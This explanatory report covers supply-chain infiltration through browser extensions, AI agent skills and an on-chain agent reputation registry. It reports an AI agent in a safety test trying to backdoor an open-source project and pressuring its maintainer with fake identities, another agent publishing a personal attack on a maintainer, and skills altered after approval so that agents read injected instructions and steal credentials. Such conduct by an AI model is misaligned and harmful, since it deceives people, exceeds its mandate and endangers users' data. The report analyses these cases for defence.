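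Known attempts by AI agents to insert malicious code have so far been fast rather than patient. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, of the monitoring company Datadog, describe an agent that sent malicious contributions to various projects in early 2026, including two of Datadog's, which detected them. In July an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The attempt lasted 34 hours, as reported in The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

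AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, but nobody had told the agent to deceive people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations, where the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. The failed attempt shows that an agent may imitate the social pressure in the XZ case without being told to. It gives little evidence of how likely an agent would be to succeed if it first spent a year doing good work.

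### How maintainers responded in 2026

The more immediate problem for most maintainers was the volume of poor AI-generated contributions. *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (Wiles, 2026) argues that the effort of contributing used to keep many bad proposals away. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) says that accepted contributions impress employers and that AI has made them easy to get.

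*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that projects rarely accepted contributions that maintainers had identified as low-quality AI work, and typically closed them within three days. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in 14 percent of cases. But the study covers only contributions that maintainers flagged, so it cannot show how much AI-written code they accept without noticing or objecting. A count of this kind leaves out Kai Gritun's accepted changes, and would also leave out those of a careful infiltrator.

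Projects have responded by restricting contributions in several ways. The plotting library Matplotlib requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. After a volunteer maintainer enforced this rule by rejecting an agent's proposal, the agent published a personal attack on him, according to his account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, reports tighter contribution rules at projects including Rust, the game engine Godot and the data-transfer tool curl. GitHub now lets maintainers limit proposals to people they have already added to a project.

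These measures save reviewers' time, but Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that they don't solve the problem of trust. The malicious releases in both XZ and Shai-Hulud, a later attack that spread through software packages, came from accounts that the projects already trusted. Chiang wants more capacity for review and better control of permissions. Closing a project to strangers would make it harder for the next Jia Tan to build a record there, but also harder for an honest successor to appear, and it would make each existing trusted account more valuable to steal.

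Some projects have gone further and replaced outside contributors with their own agents. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) lists Flue and the drawing tool tldraw among those that refuse outside code. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had almost 800 proposed changes waiting by late June and began using agents to handle them. Typically, according to MacManus, agents sort the proposals, write a fix and review it before a human decides whether to accept it. That human may be the only person who examines the code, and people who supervise coding agents often miss hidden defects.

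## Browser extensions and agent skills that changed after approval

What online stores approve as a browser extension or an AI agent's skill can change before people use it, whereas a maintainer who accepts a code change can read the exact lines that will enter the project. A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking adverts, and many have permission to read the pages a user visits. An extension's publisher can release a new version at any time, and the browser normally installs it without asking. Some extensions and skills also fetch material from the web as they run, so their behaviour can change even if the approved files stay the same.

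Because an extension or skill can change after review, an infiltrator can submit a harmless version, wait until many people have installed it, and then alter it.

A store can narrow the gap by checking again later. Suppose it re-checks each extension every *T* days, and each check has a chance *d* of recognising a harmful change. If the change is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, the average dwell time from the first harmful act is

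*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2).

Checks run every 30 days would find the change after 15 days on average if they never missed it. If each check had only a 6 percent chance of finding it, the average would be about 16 months. The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so it underestimates the delay for a store that keeps repeating an automated test that misses the same things each time.

### ShadyPanda's extensions

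In December 2025, Koi Security blamed a group it calls ShadyPanda for spyware and other harmful code in Chrome and Edge browser extensions. The extensions had about 4.3 million users in total. Koi believes the group is based in China.

Five of the extensions resemble patient infiltrators. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), all five operated legitimately for years, and three had been in the stores since 2018 or 2019. One of the five, a tool for clearing a browser's stored files called Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installs and both "Featured" and "Verified" badges. Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) explains that the Chrome team awards such badges to extensions that follow technical best practices and meet a high design standard.

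In mid-2024, when the five extensions had about 300,000 installs between them, the group released an update containing a backdoor. Chrome and Edge installed it automatically. Each affected browser then contacted the group's server every hour and ran whatever code it received. Koi found that the extensions were collecting browsing histories, but the group could have sent code that did something else at any time. For the oldest extensions, dwell time was about seven years from entry and up to a year and a half from the backdoor update.

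The other 4 million users had installed five Edge extensions that the publisher of Clean Master's Edge version released in 2023. One of them, WeTab, replaces the browser's new-tab page and had 3 million installs. Koi said WeTab sent browsing histories, searches and mouse clicks to outside servers. Information Age reports that WeTab's publisher disputed this, saying several rounds of internal checks had found no backdoor or malicious behaviour. Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine (*ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*) that it had removed from its store all the extensions identified as malicious. WeTab was still in Chrome's store when Information Age published its article, although Google told Fox News that none of the extensions on Koi's list were live there.

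Reports of the campaign often mention 145 extensions, but the total of 4.3 million users covers only the ten described above. Infosecurity Magazine and Information Age say the 145 were part of an earlier 2023 scheme, in which wallpaper and productivity extensions secretly earned commissions on users' purchases. Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* instead gives 145 as the number linked to the campaign since 2018, 20 on Chrome and 125 on Edge.

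### Whether ShadyPanda planned to wait

Tuval Admoni, the Koi researcher who wrote the report, describes the strategy as "build trust, accumulate users, then weaponize via a single update". He linked the schemes through shared servers and similarities in the code. These links suggest that one group controlled the extensions, but they don't show that the group already intended in 2018 to attack in 2024.

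Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) gives a different sequence, in which the group learned from its 2023 scheme that it could get away with malicious updates to existing extensions. If so, the publisher may have run honest extensions for about five years before deciding to misuse them. It would then have turned against the tier after admission, as Hanssen probably did, and the years before 2023 would not count as waiting.

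ShadyPanda ran both quick and slow attacks. Stores removed many of the extensions in its quick schemes within weeks or months, but the five older extensions kept their backdoor for much longer, which suggests that being established helped them avoid removal.

But they accounted for only 7 percent of the 4.3 million users. The rest came from Edge extensions that had been available for less than three years, and accounts differ on whether these were harmless at first. According to Information Age, the spyware arrived in later updates, while Cybersecurity Help mentions only a spyware module built into the extensions. Waiting may have given the group deeper control over each browser, but it probably wasn't how the group reached most of its users.

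Malwarebytes calls a wait of several years "exceptional" and thinks criminals rarely have the time for it. Shorter waits may be more common. *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions* (Malwarebytes, 2025) describes 18 other extensions with more than two million installs, some of which had verification badges or featured placement. Malwarebytes notes that criminals can add malicious code through an update once an extension has been in the store for a while. Waiting may also take a publisher little work, because a useful extension attracts users with only occasional maintenance.

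### Google's reviews and the record

Admoni accused the stores of "static analysis at submission, trust after approval, no ongoing monitoring". Static analysis means inspecting code without running it. According to Google's *Check on your review status*, every new version goes through an automated review, and some also get a manual review. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, long-standing developers and those with many users are not exempt, and staff periodically review extensions already in the store.

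Google makes one exception, letting developers skip review when they change only "safe static rules", which are simple instructions such as a list of web addresses to block. An update that added a backdoor would still need review.

Koi's description is therefore too strong as an account of Google's policy, but Google's screening did not keep the ShadyPanda backdoor from users. Reviewers could have examined the update that contained the backdoor, but not the code that the group might later send through it without another update. Google says it also periodically compares what extensions do with their stated purposes. That check can reveal this kind of change, but it apparently took more than a year to catch this one, if it did so at all before Koi's investigation.

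Scrutiny may also fall as an extension gets older. Google lists four signals that can lead to a closer review: a new developer, a new extension, a request for dangerous permissions and a significant change to the code. An established extension no longer triggers the first two, and reviewers who rarely find anything wrong with such extensions may look less carefully. Malwarebytes says updates "don't get the same attention" as new extensions. Google's guidance does not give detection rates for harmful code in new extensions and in updates, which would show whether updates get less scrutiny.

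Reviewers' workload is also growing. In *PSA*, Benz (2026) told Chrome developers in April that a surge of new extensions had lengthened the wait for approval of both new submissions and updates. The longer queue puts pressure on the store to shorten reviews, though it doesn't prove that they became less thorough.

Google reported in June 2024 that less than 1 percent of that year's installs from its store were found to include malware. The figure can include only malware that someone has found, so it would have left out Clean Master while its backdoor went unnoticed.

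In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) compared the Chrome and Edge stores using records from June 2022 to March 2025. They started with 79 extensions that Google had removed for malware and that had a counterpart on Edge, usually from the same developer. Microsoft had removed 43 of the counterparts. They compared the code of the rest with the versions Google had removed and found 11 malicious extensions still available on Edge, with almost 134,000 users. These had stayed there for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions, and some had received updates in that time.

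In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious and available. Microsoft confirmed five of them and removed those within a day, so at least those five were probably not difficult to investigate. Microsoft could have learned which extensions to examine from removals that Google had already made public. The study is less informative about Google's own screening because it starts from malware that Google caught. It also cannot show how many of the extensions were benign when the stores first approved them.

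Removing an extension from a store does not always remove it from users' browsers. If Google classifies an extension as malware, Chrome disables it on every device and users cannot turn it back on. For an ordinary policy violation, Chrome disables the extension only if the problem remains unresolved for several weeks, and users can re-enable it.

Chaudhry and colleagues found that these labels can change or arrive late. Google removed one extension in July 2024 without publishing a reason and labelled it malware only in March 2025, although the extension had not changed in between. Another 6,382 removals in their data had a malware label. No reason was published for 72 percent of all removals, but developers may have withdrawn many of those extensions themselves. The data also included 104 extensions that had returned to Chrome's store after a removal and that Google had labelled as malware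 at some point.

### AIR's test of an agent skill

Skills for AI agents have the same weakness, and an agent gives a skill's instructions roughly the same authority as a request from its user. In June 2026, the security company AIR reported that it had tested what could happen if a skill changed after approval. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page. The maintainers of a popular collection of 156 skills accepted it after a few days, and every scanner that AIR tried marked it as safe. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

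The skill directed agents to a web page outside the approved package. AIR controlled that page and changed it after people had installed the skill. By design, the new instructions only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR says it counted about 26,000 agents this way, including some on corporate accounts.

Public records support part of this account. A listing on a skill registry run by the software company Vercel, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows the skill as part of the collection, with 27,500 installs since 2 May. A scanner's report, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated a skill of the same name safe on 23 April and wrongly attributed AIR's website to the design tool's maker. Three weeks before AIR's announcement, Trail of Bits had also shown that several skill scanners could miss harmful skills.

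Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the number of agents, the presence of corporate accounts, or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out that AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills.

The registry's figure makes AIR's total plausible but does not confirm it. If every install came through skills.sh, 26,000 agents would mean that about 95 percent of installs led to an agent running the changed instructions. That seems high, because people often install tools they never use. But some people may have installed the skill directly from the collection, and the registry might not have counted those installs. The two figures also come from different dates.

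AIR's skill joined an established collection, so it appeared beside a count of more than 36,000 GitHub stars that users had given to the whole collection. An infiltrator that can borrow a reputation this way has less reason to spend years building one. Clean Master, which had more than 200,000 installs, operated legitimately for about five years before its harmful update, whereas AIR's skill gained 27,500 installs in less than three months with the help of an advertisement.

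The clean scanner results were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the scanners checked only the submitted package and not the page it relied on. The Next Web cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings. Some disagreement is useful if the scanners detect different problems, but with so little overlap, a pass from any one of them is weak evidence that a package is safe.

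A harmless skill can also become dangerous if someone else gains control of a page it uses. AIR later reported that 925 available skills relied on dead links. Sequoia's *Partnering with Air* says that AIR took over those links and gained control of about 134,000 agents as a result. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, and the figures are again the company's own. If they are roughly right, registries need to watch for abandoned web addresses as well as hostile publishers. Vetting the skills' publishers more carefully would not have helped, because they may have done nothing wrong.

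### Cloned skills that turned malicious

AIR's skill was a demonstration, but criminals have used the same kind of delay. In August 2026 Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, described a campaign on skills.sh. As The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports, the attackers published harmless copies of real skills under similar names. After the copies had accumulated installs, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords, access keys and other credentials and send them to the attackers' servers.

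One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stressed that this was the total number of downloads, not the number of unique victims. One person who installed a skill on three computers could add three to the total, and so could an automated system that reinstalled it for each of three jobs.

The total may also include people who received only a harmless version. Browsers update extensions automatically, so ShadyPanda's backdoor could reach people who had installed Clean Master years earlier. A skill, by contrast, is often a set of files copied to the user's computer. If the publisher changes the original, a user who keeps the old copy may never receive the change, unless the skill fetches its instructions from the web. In that case, waiting would improve the attacker's reputation with new users but would not give the attacker control over all the earlier ones.

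Zenity (2026) also reported dozens of malicious skills in public registries. One had more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months, during which it became one of the 150 most popular skills on its registry. Other users may take that popularity as a sign of safety.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and related material within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that anyone who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand. Chrome, by contrast, can currently disable a malicious extension on every device that has it. But disabling a program does not recover credentials it has already sent to someone else.

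### What the reported figures count

Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against the problems they describe and benefit from reporting large numbers. Their findings may still be accurate. Microsoft removed extensions after Koi's report, and Vercel and GitHub acted on Zenity's. But removals only support the claim that something was malicious. They don't show how many people it harmed.

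| Reported figure | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 | Installs of five older ShadyPanda extensions when the backdoor arrived | Koi |
| Over 4 million | Installs of five newer ShadyPanda extensions on Edge | Koi |
| Almost 134,000 | Users of 11 malicious extensions that remained on Edge | Chaudhry and colleagues |
| 27,500 | Installs of AIR's skill | skills.sh |
| About 26,000 | Agents that sent information to AIR | AIR |
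| Over 1.7 million | Total downloads of one family of cloned skills | Zenity |

None of these figures measures losses. One stolen key to a company's cloud account could do more harm than a thousand stolen browsing histories, so the case with the most installs may not be the most harmful. Like the records of spies and thefts, the figures also leave out attackers who gave up or have not been discovered.

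### Faults in the approval mechanism

The systems that deliver approved software to users can also fail, and flaws in two of them came to light in autumn 2026. One was version pinning, which ties an installation to one exact version of a plugin (a package that adds functions to an agent or other program) so that later changes don't reach the user unnoticed. If pinning fails, users may run a version that nobody approved for them. The other was trusted publishing, which npm offers for JavaScript packages. It lets a project's automated build system release a package without a long-lived access key that someone might steal. A flaw there may lead a registry to accept a release that the project's maintainers never intended. Fixing either kind of flaw protects later installations, but operators may also need to re-check versions installed or released while it existed.

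### How marketplaces responded

Skill marketplaces have mostly responded by adding more scanning. ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, began screening published skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, after early malicious campaigns on the marketplace. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub removed the skills used in those campaigns or marked them as malicious. On 1 June 2026, ClawHub announced that the chip maker NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

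More scanners should catch more of the harmful material that attackers put in a skill from the start, but they help less with later changes if each one examines only the submitted files. The Hacker News lists an NVIDIA scanner among those that checked only the package of AIR's skill, so adding such a tool would not by itself catch changes made after review.

Zenity's free service, AI Total, has an agent run a skill in a closed test environment that contains fake credentials, and records which websites the agent contacts and what it does with the files. This can reveal harmful instructions that the skill fetches from the web, which an inspection of its files would miss. But the result applies only to what the skill fetched during the test. A registry would have to repeat the test for as long as the skill relied on outside pages, and an attacker could still steal credentials between tests.

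## ERC-8004: a public registry that scores AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for collecting better evidence about AI agents than install counts provide. Anyone can register an agent on a blockchain, and its customers can publish ratings that strangers can check before paying it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and it has run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026.

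Anyone can register, so the registry is not itself a vetted tier. A buyer or marketplace can use it to create one by admitting only agents whose ratings pass a threshold.

### Three registries and no official score

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file in which the owner describes the agent and its services. The identity is a token, which the owner can sell or give away. According to the standard published by Ethereum, the registry ties the file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

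The Reputation Registry holds customers' feedback. Each record contains a number and can include labels for what the number measures, such as uptime or revenue, and a link to evidence, such as proof of payment. Anyone can leave feedback except the agent's owner and the operators the owner has authorised. Reviewers can revoke their feedback, but the record stays visible.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running the same task again. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no live version of it on the blockchains they studied.

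No registry produces an official score. The software can return an average, but whoever asks for it must choose which reviewers to count. De Rossi and colleagues expected specialised services to do the scoring, and some now do. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* uses a published formula to score every agent from 0 to 100, with separate scores for feedback, validation, reliability and resistance to fake identities. Another service could calculate a different score from the same records.

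An earlier draft of the standard limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorise each reviewer. The version in use has neither rule, so reviewers can report quantities such as revenue, and an agent cannot refuse authorisation to a customer who might complain. False feedback is also easier to submit.

### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the standard's launch on each blockchain until 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents, but most were not working services. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BSC and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. One template for an AI trading agent accounted for 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BSC.

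| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspicious | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
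| Median cost of a feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The numbers in the feedback often measure different things. On Base, 730 records listed an agent's revenue, usually far above 100, in the same field that other reviewers used for ratings. Even records with the same label can use different scales. Among 19 Ethereum records labelled "review", the median was 4 but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

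Little of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7 and 100 percent of records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because reviewers might have paid without recording it, Xiong and colleagues also searched the Base blockchain for payments of the type used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for services automatically. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone. Customers could have paid in some other way, but a stranger can't use the registry to tell them apart from people who never used the agent.

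### How the study identified suspicious reviewers

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils, multiple identities controlled by one person, by tracing who funded the reviewers' accounts. An account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody must fund it before it can leave feedback. They traced the first account to fund each reviewer and, if that account was also a reviewer, the first to fund it, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding chains led back to the same source. Reviewers on different blockchains counted as one group if the same address had funded them.

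Across the three blockchains, removing the flagged reviewers would leave 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents, or 82 percent, with no feedback at all.

Reviewers who share a funder are not necessarily fake. Thousands of unrelated customers may first receive currency from the same exchange, and a company may fund accounts for its users. The study excluded funding by smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) but did not report excluding exchanges' accounts. The flagged reviewers therefore warrant investigation, but the true share of fakes on Base could be well below 90.6 percent.

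Some groups behaved in ways that make coordination much more likely. On BSC, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all the feedback there. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. The main count probably misses this group because the money came from a contract, so the method can also underestimate the problem.

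The purpose of this feedback is less clear. On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers mostly raised scores, as one would expect if they were promoting the agents. Where an agent also had other feedback, removing theirs lowered its score by a median of 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents that listed a service. On BSC, removing the flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 9.1 points, and the group of 20 most often gave a rating of 70, which would be an unusual rating for promotion. Some of the activity may be automated testing or an attempt to make the registry look busy.

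### What it costs to change a score

Scores are easy to change partly because most agents have little feedback. An agent with a single rating of 80 reaches an average of 90 when someone adds a 100. Xiong and colleagues found that one more top rating would lift the median agent on each blockchain to 90, even if the registry ignored anything above 100. On Base, that rating would cost $0.0027 in transaction fees.

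The cost of inflating a score rises only in proportion to the amount of honest feedback. An agent with 200 ratings that average 80 would need another 200 top ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 54 cents on Base. Without a limit on the size of a rating, one extreme number can outweigh any realistic amount of honest feedback.

The study compares these costs with what agents earn. The median Base agent with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to it had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a feedback record. This shows that manipulation is cheap, but not that it is profitable. An attacker profits only if a customer sends money because of the score, and the study did not measure whether anyone had lost money that way. Because so little money passes through most agents, the registry also offers only weak support so far for the claim that value concentrates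 in trusted tiers.

### How much a good reputation can secure

Suppose that every rating is honest. A good reputation then discourages cheating because the agent would lose future business, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that deterrent is. Let an agent earn a profit of *v* in each period, and let *d* be the value today of a dollar it expects in the next period. If it cheats once, takes *G* and never works again, it gives up

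*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*).

The agent gains nothing by cheating as long as *G* is at most this sum. With *v* = $10 and *d* = 0.99, the limit is $990, and reputation alone should not secure more than that. The limit falls quickly if the agent's owner is less patient or expects the business to close soon, and at *d* = 0.9 it is $90.

This limit applies to the total amount risked by all the customers the agent could cheat at the same time. If five customers each risk $300, each may feel safe, but the agent could take $1,500 by cheating them all.

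The typical paid agent on Base received $0.70 over about 14 weeks, or 5 cents a week. Even if all of that were profit and *d* were 0.99 per week, the agent's reputation would secure only about $5. Some payments are missing from the data, so the true figure may be higher.

**Saboteurs.** The calculation assumes that the agent wants the future business. A saboteur wants to do damage, or has a sponsor who does, so losing $10 a week will not deter it. The people who robbed Drift, for example, did not want to remain its customers. A saboteur's good conduct in small matters can be part of the attack. In his 1985 article *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel analysed an informant who may secretly be an enemy, and who can gain by telling the truth until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worthwhile.

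**New identities.** An agent that can return under another name loses only the earnings it misses while rebuilding its reputation. If that takes five periods, the limit in the example drops from $990 to about $49. False reviews could shorten the wait, since ten feedback records on Base cost about three cents. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that a community can still sustain cooperation if all newcomers, including honest ones, "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a record.

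An owner can transfer an ERC-8004 identity to someone else, and its feedback goes with it. An owner who expects to keep earning $10 a period should want about $990 for the identity, so a thief who bought it would need to steal more than $990 to profit. But an owner who is about to close the business may accept $100, and the buyer then risks only $100. Scoring services could discount feedback from before a sale, but they could not treat every transfer as suspicious, because platforms often register agents on behalf of their users. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it received.

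Cheap reviews and purchased accounts also reduce the need for patience. They lower the cost of behaving well while waiting (*C* in the inequality that compares waiting with an immediate attack) to a few cents or the price of an account. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust through code contributions, but an infiltrator that only has to reach a score threshold may not need to wait at all.

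### AgentValve: limiting payments by who trusts whom

One response is to limit how much money honest parties can lose to an agent, rather than rely on its score. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposed such a system in October. Each participant trusts particular others up to a set amount of money. A buyer can pay a seller only if one or more paths between them have enough unused trust to cover the payment. If Ann trusts Bob for $50 and Bob trusts Carol for $20, Ann can pay Carol up to $20 through that path.

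Each payment goes to the seller immediately and reserves the trust that supported it, so no other payment can rely on the same trust. The buyer then gives feedback:

- Positive feedback releases the reserved trust and adds direct trust from the buyer to the seller, equal to the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, releases the reserved trust and adds nothing.
- Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved trust.

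The guarantee is that, at any moment, the payments honest participants stand to lose to hostile ones cannot exceed the total trust they extend to them directly. Suppose two honest agents each trust a hostile agent for $10. The hostile agent can create 10,000 fake identities that all praise and trust one another, but every payment from an honest buyer must still pass through one of those two links, so the limit stays at $20.

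Someone has to extend trust first, so AgentValve relies on designated participants called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest. A new seller can buy initial trust from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. An infiltrator therefore pays a dollar for each dollar of trust it buys, however many identities it uses. The guarantee also depends on an accurate record of who has extended trust, which the blockchain supplies.

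Hostile buyers could try to wreck the network by paying honest sellers and then complaining, which would destroy trust along the path. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping path length. If a path can have at most ten links, each dollar that hostile buyers pay to honest sellers can destroy at most nine dollars of trust between honest participants. This calculation excludes refunds, so a buyer who gets its money back could do the same damage more cheaply.

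In a test with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible loss stayed the same under AgentValve but grew 10,000-fold under two simple policies based on the number or value of positive reviews. AgentValve's result follows from its design, so the test of how many honest payments it would allow was more informative.

For that test, the researchers built a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 trust links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They tried 100 payments, each of about $12 or less. Forty-four were impossible because the network did not contain enough trust. The strictest limits on paths allowed 13 payments, and the loosest allowed 50. In artificial networks where every participant had six outgoing links, the system allowed at least 98 percent of payments if it could combine two paths of up to ten links.

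AgentValve would therefore block half of the attempted payments in today's sparse market. The share blocked in actual use could be higher or lower, because the transactions in the test may not reflect whom people trust. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, also describes the registry's feedback network as sparse, with few interactions between agents. Fees are another obstacle to small purchases. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents, a lot for a service that charges 50 cents.

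A patient infiltrator can still raise its own limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers the possible loss at one moment, not the total over time, and that positive feedback increases that possible loss. An agent that sells a $10 service to satisfied customers gains $10 of trust with each sale. If it makes $1 of profit on each sale and sells once per period, its reputation secures $99 at *d* = 0.99. After ten sales it has $100 of trust, so even an agent that cares only about profit might do better to cheat. Losing future profit never deterred a saboteur, but it would have to provide real services to raise its limit, which is slower and more expensive than buying reviews.

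The system also depends on buyers noticing fraud. If they don't report it before the deadline, the seller's trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. AgentValve limits only lost payments, so a customer who pays an agent $5 to sort a confidential database risks far more than $5 if the agent copies the data.

### The case for an open registry

The strongest point in favour of ERC-8004 is that outsiders could measure its failures. Xiong and colleagues examined every feedback record, traced who had funded the reviewers and recalculated the scores without needing any company's permission. A private marketplace may have as many false reviews, but only its operator can count them. Ethereum's text acknowledges that fake identities can inflate reputations, and describes the standard's contribution as making the signals public in a common format.

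Others can also build better scores on the same records. Quicknode already ignores ratings outside the range from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting the influence of each reviewer and funding source, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. The limit on reviewers would matter, since one reviewer on Base had submitted 1,181 records about the same agent. They also want influencing a score to cost more when more money depends on it, for example by making reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute shows their review to be false.

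Requiring evidence will help only if someone checks it. On Base, the study flagged 92.6 percent of the records that claimed proof of payment, the same share as for records with no evidence. Reviewers can write anything in the proof-of-payment field, and the registry does not compare it with actual payments.

Better formulas also cannot make up for a lack of honest feedback. According to figures from the data company ASPERN from around the start of December 2026, ten addresses had written 34 percent of 911,582 ratings, and 92 percent of rated agents had exactly one rater. If that rater left a single rating, the median is the same as the average, and neither protects against a dishonest rating. A careful scoring service would have to list the trustworthiness of most registered agents as unknown. A buyer could then limit what those agents can do, which is safer than relying on a score of 100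 from one unknown account.

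## Claude Mythos Preview: access limited to vetted partners

ERC-8004 lets anyone register an agent and leaves buyers to judge it. In April 2026 Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to organisations it had chosen. This vetted tier consists of organisations and their staff, and the valuable thing inside it is the model. A few outsiders reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the tier.

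### Why companies restrict some models

A model that can find a flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker, and the two may word their requests identically. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and wanted better safeguards before releasing similar models.

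Anthropic always meant the restriction to be temporary. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted to let defenders fix as many flaws as possible before then.

### Project Glasswing's partners

Anthropic gave the model to a group it calls Project Glasswing. The group began with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

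Anthropic chose the partners itself and did not publish a full list. Tech Brew (2026) noted that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, was reportedly not among them.

The US government also influenced the group's size. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to a plan to expand the group to about 120 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, after working with the government on the expansion, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

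### OpenAI's broader programme

OpenAI chose to admit many more people. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

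The programme is now part of a product range called Daybreak. OpenAI offers individuals and organisations a tier called Daybreak Blue, in which some models refuse fewer requests. Daybreak Red is for organisations and adds specialised security models, but the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and a verified security set-up. Both tiers are off until an administrator turns them on, and members may not pass their access on to customers.

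### What Anthropic checks and monitors

Anthropic's approach has since moved closer to OpenAI's. On 6 October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers and is taking in the Glasswing partners.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | None by default |
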